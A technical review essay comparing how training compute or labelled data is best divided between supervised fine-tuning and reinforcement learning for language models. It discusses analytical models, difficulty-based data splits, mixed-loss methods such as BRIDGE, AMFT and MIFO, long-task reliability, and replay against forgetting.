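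The split hardly matters when the budget is measured in labels, but a developer who is short of compute can't assume the same. The difference in compute would be even larger with GRPO, which has to generate several answers for every problem.

### A mathematical model of the compute split

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies the compute split in a system simple enough to describe with equations. To model pretraining, a small linear network learns to compress unlabelled data into features. These become more accurate with more data and stay fixed after pretraining. A "student" then uses them to make $T$ yes-or-no decisions in a row, and a "teacher" defines the right answer to each.

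In the SFT stage, the student receives a label for every decision, but each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. When its decision differs from the label, the student shifts its weights toward the label.

The RL stage has no labels. The student earns a reward only if all $T$ decisions in an episode are right, and then strengthens all of them. After any mistake, it learns nothing from that episode. If each decision is right with probability $P$, the chance of an update is

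$$P^T .$$

A student that guesses on twelve two-way decisions has a one in 4,096 chance of getting them all right. Once it gets each decision right 90% of the time, that chance rises to 28%.

The formula explains why RL alone starts with a long plateau. SFT removes the plateau because it raises $P$ without waiting for a perfect episode. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, on grade-school mathematics. Without SFT, the model's reward stayed near zero at the start of GRPO. After only 20 to 300 steps of SFT on 747 worked answers, the reward rose sooner. The GRPO run took eight hours on one GPU, while SFT took less than an hour.

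To find the best split, they give all three stages a shared budget:

$$5M\alpha + T(\xi_{\text{SFT}} + \xi_{\text{RL}}) \le \tilde{B}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of pretraining updates, $\alpha$ is the amount of pretraining data relative to the size of the input, and the two $\xi$ terms are the durations of SFT and RL. The budget $\tilde{B}$ is in units that cancel the common factors. The researchers then search for the combination that makes the student most accurate at the end.

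The noisier the labels, the more of the budget should go to RL. When the labels are perfect, the whole fine-tuning budget is best spent on SFT. When some are wrong, SFT keeps training the student on those mistakes. In one version of the model, where the student's weights can grow freely, the error after long SFT approaches $\arccos(1-2\epsilon)/\pi$ even with unlimited pretraining data, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the student gets about 30% of its decisions wrong. The rewards in the RL stage don't have this noise, so RL can correct what the student learned from bad labels.

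Better pretraining also favours RL, presumably because the student needs less SFT before rewards become common. With pretraining held fixed, however, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split toward SFT. In this model, longer SFT both shortens the plateau and lowers the error that RL eventually reaches, although each extra stretch of SFT helps less than the one before.

When pretraining, SFT and RL compete for the same budget, pretraining takes the largest share. RL's share rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Using all three stages works better than following pretraining with SFT or RL alone. If only one of them follows pretraining, SFT works better on small budgets and RL works better on large ones, where label noise becomes the main limit.

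The advantage of SFT on small budgets is similar to what Raghavendra and colleagues found below 1,000 examples. On larger budgets, they found that the best share for preference data grew with the number of labels, whereas the mathematical model, with pretraining fixed, moves toward SFT. These results appear to disagree, but neither can be used to correct the other, because the first budget is measured in labels and the second in compute. DPO also has no early plateau caused by rare rewards, since each pair already contains a preferred answer.

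The model's RL rule updates the student after every success and never compares the reward with an average. If the student makes six decisions per episode and gets each right 99.9% of the time, it updates after 99.4% of episodes. With GRPO at the same success rate, about 95% of groups of eight would contain only successes and so be uninformative. The student in the model improves more slowly as its remaining error shrinks, but the rewards never stop producing updates. The fall in RL's share at large budgets therefore can't be evidence that GRPO runs out of signal on mastered problems.

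Every episode in the model is also equally difficult, so the student can't master some problems while still failing at others. The model counts an SFT episode and an RL episode equally against the budget, ignoring the extra compute RL needs to generate several answers. Real RL uses much more compute per problem, which would probably move the best split toward SFT. The most useful results are the directions in which noise and pretraining shift the best split, since the exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions.

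### Light, medium and heavy reinforcement learning

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compare splits in real but very small language models, with 100 million parameters. They trained the models on artificial word problems that each take a known number of arithmetic operations to solve. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then split a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning with GRPO and mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data. Mid-training is similar to SFT in that the model learns from worked solutions token by token, though the two aren't quite the same.

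Comparing the two stages requires a common unit. Zhang and colleagues convert RL into the number of mid-training tokens that would take the same number of operations:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L_{\text{total}} .$$

$N$ is the number of problems in RL, $r$ is the number of rollouts per problem, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the length of a question and answer in tokens. The factor of 5/3 is the ratio of operations per weight and token in RL to those in mid-training. RL takes 10 and mid-training takes 6. The 10 includes the usual 8 for generation and updating, plus 2 for running the reference model. Without a reference model, the factor would be 4/3.

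The experiments used six rollouts per problem and a length of 2,048 tokens, so one RL problem takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. A budget of 4.2 billion tokens covers either 8,000 steps of mid-training or 200 steps of RL, with 1,024 problems per RL step. "Light" RL gets 20% of the budget, which leaves 6,400 steps of mid-training and 40 of RL. "Medium" RL gets half. "Heavy" RL gets 80%, which leaves 1,600 steps of mid-training and 160 of RL.

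In both stages, most of the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining. The tests covered that range and also harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the reasoning was right.

| Test problems | Measure | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 11–14 operations | Pass@1 | Light RL at every budget |
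| 15–20 operations | Pass@1 | Heavy RL at every budget |
| 15–20 operations | Pass@128 | Heavy RL at 4.2 billion tokens, RL alone from 8.4 billion |

Pass@1 is the average success rate. On the kinds of problems the model had practised, most of the improvement came from mid-training, and a little RL made the answers more reliable. On longer problems, the model had no worked solutions of the right length to copy, and exploration during RL helped. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer wants reliable performance on familiar tasks or some success on harder ones.

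In other experiments from the study, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with up to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered thoroughly. This held whatever the difficulty of the problems used for RL. When RL used only problems from the upper end of this range, the reward soon stopped rising. The model hadn't mastered these problems, since pass@1 still had room to improve, but it could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts.

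Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harder familiar problems in the pretraining data. When it was a fifth, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the model performed better overall but gained less from RL, much as Ding and colleagues found with longer SFT.

The conversion between the stages is approximate. It counts every rollout as maximum length, so it overstates the compute RL uses when answers are short. But it measures operations rather than time, and generating answers is slow. A developer who pays by the hour would get much less RL for the same money, which would make the lighter mixes more attractive.

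The main comparison sets 1 billion tokens of mid-training against 100 steps of RL, which equal 2.1 billion tokens by the formula. This mismatch would favour RL, so it can't explain why light RL did better on the familiar problems. The further experiments follow the formula and show the same pattern across several budgets.

Biology provides a test outside arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to reason about DNA, RNA and proteins. Longer SFT raised one small model's accuracy on familiar disease pathways from about 0.68 after one pass over the data to 0.90 after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, its accuracy peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell back to 0.68 after 32.

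RL after SFT raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about 0.05, and most of the gain came in the first few passes. Under a fixed budget, Fesser and colleagues got the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar cases from brief SFT and a larger share of RL. This agrees with the arithmetic results on harder problems and suggests that choosing a split by testing only on familiar cases may result in too little RL.

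### Choosing within the flat region

With a fixed budget of more than about 1,000 labelled examples, the evidence favours dividing them between the two stages rather than putting nearly all of them into one. A developer can then test splits on a small model to find roughly which ones work well. Searching for the perfect ratio is rarely worthwhile, because the differences between good splits are often no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

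Within the flat region, the developer can also save compute by giving more of the labels to SFT. Suppose there are 10,000 labels, and giving SFT either 25% or 75% of them leads to nearly the same score. If one SFT example takes one unit of compute and one GRPO problem with eight rollouts takes 10.7, the 25% split takes about 82,500 units and the 75% split about 34,200, which is less than half as much.

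That choice is safe only if the test resembles what the model will face in use. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of task, and leave open whether the region stays in the same place on unfamiliar ones. The experiments on arithmetic and biology suggest that the region may move toward RL. A developer who cares about harder problems should include some in the small-model search before giving most of the budget to SFT.

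A flat curve can also hide waste. Suppose SFT and RL each get 5,000 problems, and after SFT the model has already mastered 2,000 of the RL problems. Those 2,000 labels and their rollouts contribute almost nothing, so the model effectively learns from only 3,000 problems during RL. Moving the 2,000 labels elsewhere might change the score by only a point or two, because scores rise slowly with data, so the curve wouldn't show that two-fifths of the RL problems added almost nothing.

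Deciding which problems go to RL can matter more than deciding how many, as Kolekar and colleagues' targeted run suggests.

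## Would dividing the problems or mixing the stages waste less?

A developer can assign each problem to one of the two stages, much as Kolekar and colleagues did with whole skills, or combine the stages and train on worked examples and rewards in the same run. Assigning problems individually could keep those the model has mastered out of RL altogether. Combining the stages changes what the model learns from each problem, but the model usually still generates a full group of rollouts for every one.

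### Easy problems for SFT, hard ones for RL

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the training questions by how much reasoning each one needs, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language model. Naming the capital of France is a 1, and proving that no program can decide whether any given program will halt is a 5. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SFT on the questions rated 1 to 3, using answers written by the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and with GRPO on the questions rated 4 or 5.

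An earlier comparison had suggested this split. When the researchers trained models on the same problems with either SFT or RL alone, SFT did better in both mathematics and science as the number of problems grew. They argue that trial and error is a poor way to acquire facts. A model that doesn't know a physics formula is unlikely to find it by chance, whereas a worked example contains it.

The main runs used WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that ranges from history to physics. Many of its answers are too varied for a simple program to check, so another language model judged them.

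| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 8.1 | 27.9 |
| RL only | 62.8 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| SFT only | 68.6 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| SFT, then more SFT on hard problems | 68.6 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 41.4 |
| SFT, then RL on random problems | 68.6 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT on easy problems, RL on hard ones | 68.4 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 16.7 | 43.8 |

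RL on random problems added 1.1 points over SFT alone, and dividing the problems by difficulty added another 0.9. Finishing with more SFT on the hard problems didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come merely from seeing those problems last. Scores on MMLU-Pro, the test that depends most on knowledge, didn't improve.

The 0.9-point advantage is weak evidence for the division itself. About 60% of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question test of expert-level science, where it amounts to about four questions. The comparison with random problems also changes both stages at once, because SFT gets easier questions and RL gets harder ones. On a second data set, Webscale-RL, the divided recipe averaged 39.6 and SFT alone averaged 37.7, but no run used a random split, so the gain could come from RL on any problems.

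In another experiment, Hu and colleagues started from the SFT model and ran RL separately on each level of difficulty. The training reward rose slightly, but scores on GPQA-Diamond gradually declined, except when the training problems came from levels 4 and 5. When they started from the base model instead, scores slowly rose. RL on easy problems seems to have made the fine-tuned model worse at something it could already do.

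The ratings don't show whether the model had mastered that material, because they are based on the text of the question and not on the performance of the model being trained. A question about an obscure date gets a 1 even if the model always answers it wrongly, and a long derivation gets a 5 even if the model never fails. Hu and colleagues plot the average reward for each level during RL, which is effectively the success rate at that level. But they didn't use it to sort the questions, and an average doesn't show which ones the model always solves.

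Difficulty also varies with subject. Mathematics makes up roughly 78% of the questions at level 4 and 96% at level 5, while the lower levels are spread across business, psychology, biology and other subjects. The experiment therefore largely compares RL on mathematics with RL on general knowledge. Mathematical answers are probably also easier for the judging model to check, which would have made the rewards at the lower levels noisier.

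Surprisingly, training on all this mathematics did little to improve the model's math scores. With WebInstruct-Verified, the divided recipe beat SFT alone by 0.1 points on AIME 2024, 0.4 on AIME 2025 and 1.5 on MATH500. With Webscale-RL, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.6 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these differences may be noise, but they don't suggest that the hard questions provided much useful signal for RL.

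### Hard problems for SFT, solvable ones for RL

In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the problems in nearly the opposite way. They measured difficulty by the model's own success rate over 64 attempts at each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. A problem counts as simple at a success rate of 0.75 or more, hard below 0.25, and medium in between. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 2,616 problems were simple, 2,869 medium and 1,988 hard. For Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, 3,504 were simple.

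They then organised the training around three data sets.

| Data set | Stage | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | First round of SFT | Medium problems, followed by hard problems with rewritten solutions |
| Consolidation | RL | Every problem with at least one correct rollout after SFT |
| Recycled | Next round of SFT | Problems where every rollout failed, with corrections from a stronger model |

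The hard solutions need rewriting because a very small model learns poorly from a large model's reasoning. A larger model scores each step on how much the rest of the solution depends on it and how abruptly it follows from what came before. The average loss on the step's tokens measures how unlikely the step is for the small model. The method fills in abrupt jumps, drops difficult steps that matter little, and rewrites important but unlikely steps in a simpler form, which the small model also practices separately. After SFT on medium and then hard problems, the Qwen model averaged 42.94 with the rewritten solutions and 42.11 with the originals.

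For the recycled set, the stronger model finds the first error in one of the small model's wrong answers. It then uses that error to write three kinds of example, which teach the small model to identify the error, to take the correct next step and to solve the whole problem briefly.

The average over five benchmarks shows what happened when RL followed the first round of SFT.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama3.2-1B |
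|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 42.94 | 39.65 |
| SFT, then RL on all problems | 42.16 | 39.21 |
| SFT, then RL without never-solved problems | 44.15 | 41.65 |
| The same, with never-solved problems recycled | 45.27 | 43.03 |

RL on all the problems left both models slightly worse than SFT alone. Removing the never-solved problems raised the Qwen model's score from 42.16 to 44.15, slightly above SFT alone.

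This is more than one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO, since the rewards from a group of eight wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. Such groups can still do damage indirectly. They take up places in a batch of only 16 problems, so each update rests on fewer informative groups and is noisier. The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to them. And if one of the eight answers is a lucky guess, it can get a large weight. He and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

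The filter may not save any rollouts either. RL made one pass over the data, with eight rollouts per problem. If the sorting also used eight fresh rollouts per problem, it took as many rollouts as the entire unfiltered RL run.

Every run kept all-correct problems in the RL set, on the grounds that they stabilise existing skills and may still produce failures later. The experiment therefore tests the opposite end of the scale from mastery, and its result may not carry over to problems the model has mastered. Removing all-correct groups would also make room in each batch for informative ones, which might help for the same reason. There were plenty of candidates for removal, since even before SFT 35% of the training problems were simple for the Qwen model and 47% for the Llama model. But at a success rate of 0.75, which is far from mastery, about 90% of groups of eight would still contain a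 failure.

A second cycle of SFT and RL raised the Qwen model's average to 49.69, but a third lowered it to 42.66 and a fourth to 39.82, almost back to the 39.38 it had before any training. The models are also tiny, and all their training problems come from GSM8K. The untrained Llama model scored only 5.77% on MAWPS, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, so some of its improvement must have come from learning how to present an answer.

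The two divisions conflict mostly in wording. In *DeReason*, a hard question is one that needs many steps, while in *Learning What to Learn* it is one the model usually fails. A model with half a billion parameters can't learn by RL from problems it never solves, but a 4-billion-parameter model that has been through SFT probably solves many long problems some of the time. Both recipes are consistent with reserving RL for problems the current model gets right sometimes but not always. Neither paper tests the effect of removing the problems the model always gets right.

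### New tasks for RL

A developer can also hold some problems back for RL without sorting them by difficulty. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those problems would have done as much good as extra SFT examples. The study used office tasks, in which the agent had to read a few real documents or spreadsheets and produce a report, workbook or presentation. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the worked examples for SFT, and during RL another model scored the finished files against a checklist averaging 15 items.

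They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and tested it on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks.

| Training | GDPval score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4 |
| SFT on 3,000 tasks | 45.3 |
| SFT on 4,000 tasks | 45.5 |
| SFT on 3,000 tasks, RL on another 1,000 | 51.0 |

The last thousand tasks added 0.2 points when used as SFT examples and 5.7 points when used as RL tasks. SFT had stopped helping on this test, but the model was still far from mastering the work. RL after SFT was clearly worthwhile here, and a developer who took the flat SFT curve as a sign of mastery would have stopped training too early.

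Before training, the model made an average of 6.7 tool calls per task and delivered a file 86.8% of the time. SFT taught it to persist, raising the average to 39 calls, but it got stuck more often and delivered a file only 78.2% of the time. After RL, it made 33 calls and delivered a file 90.9% of the time. If an undelivered file scores zero, the average score on delivered work was about 58 after SFT and 56 after RL, so nearly all of RL's gain in overall score could come from finishing more tasks. Lower quality on the additional tasks may have pulled down the RL average, since Pan and colleagues found that when both models finished a task, the RL model's work was more often better.

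The comparison holds the number of tasks constant but not the compute. RL used four rollouts per task. If each was as long as a worked example, a task took more than five times as many operations in RL as in SFT. The rewards were also graded, so a task the model reliably finished could still provide a signal. These details don't undermine the value of RL here, but they mean the experiment provides little evidence about problems a model has mastered.

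### Adding the two losses together

The simplest way to mix the stages is to add the SFT loss to the RL loss and minimise the sum. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Two-Stage Training* that this did worse than RL alone on all three models they tried. The worked examples for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, and copying its long solutions can pull a small model away from shorter solutions it already got right.

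Their own method, BRIDGE, tries to keep only the imitation that helps the model earn rewards. It adds a small set of extra weights, $w$, to the model's main weights, $\theta$. At each step, BRIDGE does the following.

1. It updates $\theta$ with a weighted combination of the SFT and RL gradients.
2. It updates a second copy of the main weights, $\hat\theta$, with the RL gradient alone.
3. It compares the two versions on the same rollouts and adjusts $w$ to increase

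$$J_{\text{meta}} = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\,\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w)-J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big].$$

$J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the worked examples, $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The difference in square brackets is the reward that imitation adds beyond what RL achieves alone. Because $w$ is part of the model in both versions, changing it changes the direction in which the examples move $\theta$. When Chen and colleagues switched off the third step for Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score fell from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same score as simply adding the losses gives.

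They trained on about 8,500 problems from MATH, with eight rollouts each, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B score | Hours | Qwen3-8B score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 32.2 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 38.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 12.3 | 45.5 | 39.1 |
| Losses added together | 29.4 | – | 40.1 | – |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 6.9 | 49.9 | 33.5 |

BRIDGE took 44% less time than the two-stage sequence on the smaller 3B model and 14% less on the larger one, but it needed 29% and 11% more memory per device. The saving on the 3B model was large mainly because, in the two-stage sequence, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions taught the model to write very long answers, which slowed every rollout in the RL stage. It had little to do with problems the model had already mastered. RL alone reached the same accuracy as the two-stage sequence in half the time, so the SFT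 stage was wasted effort on this model.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that the shortest worked examples led to lower scores after RL, so shortening the examples may not work as a simpler remedy.

The gains in accuracy also depend heavily on one small test. On the 8B model, BRIDGE beat the two-stage sequence by 4.4 points on average, and about 80% of that gain came from AMC 2023, where it solved seven more problems out of 40. It did slightly worse on MATH500. Still, BRIDGE had the highest average on all three models, which would be unlikely if the method made no difference.

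The results outside mathematics are a stronger argument for BRIDGE. The 3B model averaged 32.6 on coding and science tests before training. SFT followed by RL improved its mathematics but lowered that average to 24.8, while BRIDGE raised it to 38.7.

Under BRIDGE, the model still generates eight answers to a problem it has mastered. If all eight are correct, the RL gradients are zero, but the SFT gradient continues to pull the model toward the expert's solution. SFT could have produced this update without any rollouts.

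### Learning the balance during training

He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, keep a weighted sum of the two losses but adjust the weight as training proceeds:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}} .$$

At intervals, the method estimates how a small change in $\mu$ would affect the expected reward $U$ on a separate set of validation problems. For a single training step of size $\alpha$, the estimate works out as

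$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu} \approx \alpha\,\nabla_\theta U\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta L_{\text{RL}}-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}\big].$$

This is positive when a step on the worked examples would raise the validation reward more than a step on the RL loss, and the method then increases $\mu$. It also watches the model's entropy between these estimates. The paper describes raising $\mu$ when the model becomes too erratic and lowering it when the model becomes too uniform. (The printed update rule has the opposite sign, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.)

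In practice, training shifted from mostly imitation at the start to mostly RL later on. The method also begins with a short period of SFT. Removing that period lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.3 to 56.2. The method therefore still moves from SFT to RL, but gradually. With the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary SFT followed by RL averaged 54.6, and SRFT, the single-stage method mentioned earlier, averaged 59.5.

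The claimed savings come from two visual tasks. One is a card game called General Points, where the target was a 60% win rate on cards that looked different from those in training.

| Method | Training steps | SFT samples | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 480 | 0 | 30,720 |
| SFT, then RL | 420 | 60,000 | 21,760 |
| LUFFY | 400 | 32,000 | 22,400 |
| AMFT | 310 | 49,600 | 15,840 |

On these figures AMFT needed 27% fewer rollouts than the two-stage sequence. I would not put much weight on them.

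In the paper's main results, the two-stage model has a win rate of only 52.0% on this test and RL alone has 41.2%, so neither should have reached the target. On the other task, navigating street scenes, the two-stage model scores 77.8% in the main results but supposedly never got past 68.5% in the efficiency comparison. The rollout counts also leave out the extra computation needed to estimate the effect of $\mu$.

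Adjusting $\mu$ could help a little once a model has mastered its RL problems. The RL gradient would then be close to zero, and if the worked examples still improved the validation reward, the method would shift weight back to them. But it would keep generating rollouts for the mastered problems at the same rate.

### Using SFT only where RL fails

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents MIFO, a method that alternates between RL and SFT. MIFO starts with GRPO and records how often the model solves each problem. When the success rate on a problem is at or below a threshold, MIFO adds a correct solution from a stronger model to a store of SFT examples. Once the store is full, training switches to SFT until the model has gone through all the stored examples, then returns to RL.

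SFT could undo what the preceding RL taught. Yuan and colleagues found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL did. When they discarded a random half of the gradient at every step, the final average fell by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.2 for RL. Evidently, many of SFT's changes are unnecessary, while most of the fewer changes made by RL are needed.

MIFO therefore runs SFT only on the tokens of each example where the model is most uncertain, and it freezes the parts of the network that RL has changed most. The frozen parts become trainable again when RL resumes. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT followed by RL averaged 33.5 over six benchmarks, and alternating SFT and RL without these restrictions averaged 34.0. Adding token selection alone to the alternation raised the average to 39.2, freezing alone to 38.4, and both together to 40.0.

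On the 7B model, MIFO scored 54.3 and SRFT 54.1, but MIFO used 1.5% as much SFT data and 20.4% as much RL data. It used 5.8% as much SFT data and 41.6% as much RL data as LUFFY. These savings are large, but they are relative to other mixed methods. Yuan and colleagues give no such figures for the two-stage sequence, which scored 49.3, and they report no training times. MIFO also used about as much data as ReLIFT, an earlier method that alternates RL with SFT on problems where every rollout fails. Much of the reduction in SFT data may therefore come from using SFT only on failed problems, as ReLIFT already did.

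The protection against forgetting matters less for a developer who runs SFT once and then RL, because no later SFT can overwrite what the model learned from RL. It would matter more in recipes that run SFT again after RL, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

MIFO spares the model from imitating solutions to problems it has mastered, but RL still generates rollouts for them. The method already records each problem's success rate, so skipping the problems with the highest rates on later passes would require almost no extra computation.

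### When worked examples are plentiful

The case for mixing the stages depends on how well SFT followed by RL performs. Ding and colleagues found that when 889,000 worked answers were available for SFT, the two-stage sequence had a higher performance ceiling than the mixed methods they tested, though those methods used far fewer examples.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* shows why a strong first stage is hard to beat. On a Qwen model, training reward was already above 80% when RL began after SFT, and it continued to rise. The mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, never reached that starting level. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL after SFT started at about 60%, while neither mixed method got above 30% in 500 steps. Training reward isn't the same as accuracy on new problems, and SFT had already used compute before RL began. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model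 learns more from the examples when it trains on them before RL rather than during it.

The two-stage baselines in the papers on mixing look weaker. RL added only 0.5 points to the SFT score in the AMFT comparison and 0.4 points in MIFO's 7B comparison. RL may really have had little to add, as it did after long SFT in Ding and colleagues' experiments. The small gains may also reflect a poor choice of when to stop SFT, since the two-stage sequence was very sensitive to that choice in the AMFT experiments. A mixed method that beats one of these baselines therefore doesn't necessarily beat the best two-stage sequence.

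Long worked examples make supervised fine-tuning followed by RL take more compute, as they did in the BRIDGE experiments. The Qwen model's answers averaged about 5,000 tokens when RL began and 3,700 later, so the early rollouts took the most compute.

A strong start also makes mastered problems more common. An average reward of 80% could mean that the model solves every problem 80% of the time, and then only 17% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct. It could also mean that the model always solves half the problems and solves the rest 60% of the time. About 51% of groups would then be all correct, and the model would use half its rollouts on problems it can learn nothing more from. A developer with plenty of worked examples can measure success rates after SFT and reduce the rollouts for problems the model always solves, without merging the stages.

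## Are there good reasons to keep practising mastered problems?

Running no rollouts on mastered problems could still be a mistake. A model that succeeds 95% of the time fails often enough to ruin long tasks, and it may lose the skill while training on something else. Its correct answers may also be much longer than they need to be.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an agent has to carry out 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the task. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. That is 36% when $p$ is 0.95 and 82% when $p$ is 0.99, so raising the success rate of each step by four percentage points raises that of the whole task by 46.

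Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops below a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success rate per step | Success on 20 steps | Task length at which success drops below 50% | Average attempts per failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 | 10 |
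| 0.95 | 36% | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 | 1,000 |

The last two columns grow together. Making the model reliable over tasks ten times as long is valuable, but the failures that provide the training signal become ten times as rare.

The formula is a good reason to care about the last few points of reliability, but a weaker reason to practise single steps, because it assumes that the success rate stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its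 runs.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models failed at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they did worse than at the start, so the length of the conversation also lowered accuracy.

Practising a single step exposes the model to neither problem, since every rollout starts from a short, clean history. A developer who wants a model to complete 20-step tasks reliably would do better to train it on 20-step tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time, so the model hasn't mastered it, and about 80% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. The model takes about 110 steps per failed run, compared with 100 per failure when it practises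 steps separately. The reward doesn't show which step went wrong, but the failures include the ones that long tasks cause.

More practice may not be the best remedy. Models that reason before answering did not perform worse after their own earlier mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn when answering directly, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, completed more than 100.

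### Do skills fade when practice stops?

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in four stages and tested it after each. The table shows its scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and on Natural Questions, which tests question answering with a search tool.

| Latest training stage | AIME 2026 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 |
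| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 |
| Online retail tasks | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 |

Training on retail tasks wiped out nearly all the earlier gains. Part of the search skill then came back during a stage that included no search training, so the model can't have lost it completely.

The model had mastered neither skill, since it failed more than half the time even at its best. Skills it has mastered may last longer. When Wang and colleagues had later versions of the model score text from the mathematics stage, the predictions changed mostly at tokens where the earlier model had been unsure, and hardly at all where it had been confident. A model is probably more confident on problems it always solves, though it can still be unsure of the next token when it can reliably solve a problem by several routes.

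Continuing RL on every old skill as a precaution would take a lot of resources. For agents, it requires keeping every simulated environment and scoring program working, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical. They instead replay stored successful runs through SFT, then use RL to train small add-ons for particular skills.

### Replaying old successes

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba built a more selective form of replay for agents that repair software. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), they trained three copies of Qwen3.6-27B, one for services and data, one for user-facing applications, and one for systems and tools. Each copy went through the following cycle twice.

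1. The model trains with RL, using eight rollouts per task, and the system stores every successful run.
2. The model attempts each task four more times, which gives a fresh estimate of its success rate.
3. SFT replays stored successes according to need. A task the model solved at most once in four attempts gets four successful runs, and a task it solved every time gets one.
4. The model attempts the tasks again. Before the second RL phase, the system also tests a sample of tasks that the original model had always or never solved.
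5. The next RL phase uses tasks with mixed results, plus failed tasks that the model has solved at some point. It leaves out tasks the model now always solves.

After the first RL phase, the average success rate on the 2,769 training tasks had risen by about 5.6 points, but the measured rate had fallen on 839 of them (30%). Much of this apparent forgetting could be chance, because four attempts per task give a very noisy measure of the success rate. If every task had a true success rate of 39%, the average before training, and RL changed nothing, about 36% of tasks would still seem to get worse. That figure would be lower for real tasks, which differ in difficulty.

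The same caution applies to the recovery. SFT replayed successes for 751 of the 839 tasks, and 492 of those (66%) returned to their original rate or exceeded it. About 41% would have done so by luck if nothing had changed. Replay also raised the average by another 10.5 points, nearly twice the gain from the RL phase before it. This rise is firmer evidence because it covers all the tasks.

Scores on separate test tasks also rose at every stage.

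| Stage | Services and data | User-facing applications | Systems and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| First RL | 53.5 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| First replay | 57.3 | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| Second RL | 58.7 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Second replay | 59.6 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

The first replay phase helped more than the first RL phase in all three areas, although it replayed runs that RL had produced. Zhao and colleagues chose the best checkpoint at each stage using the same test tasks, so the scores are somewhat inflated. They also didn't compare replay with continuing RL, or with replaying the same number of runs for every task. The cycle as a whole works, but they haven't tested whether it helps to match the amount of replay to each task's need.

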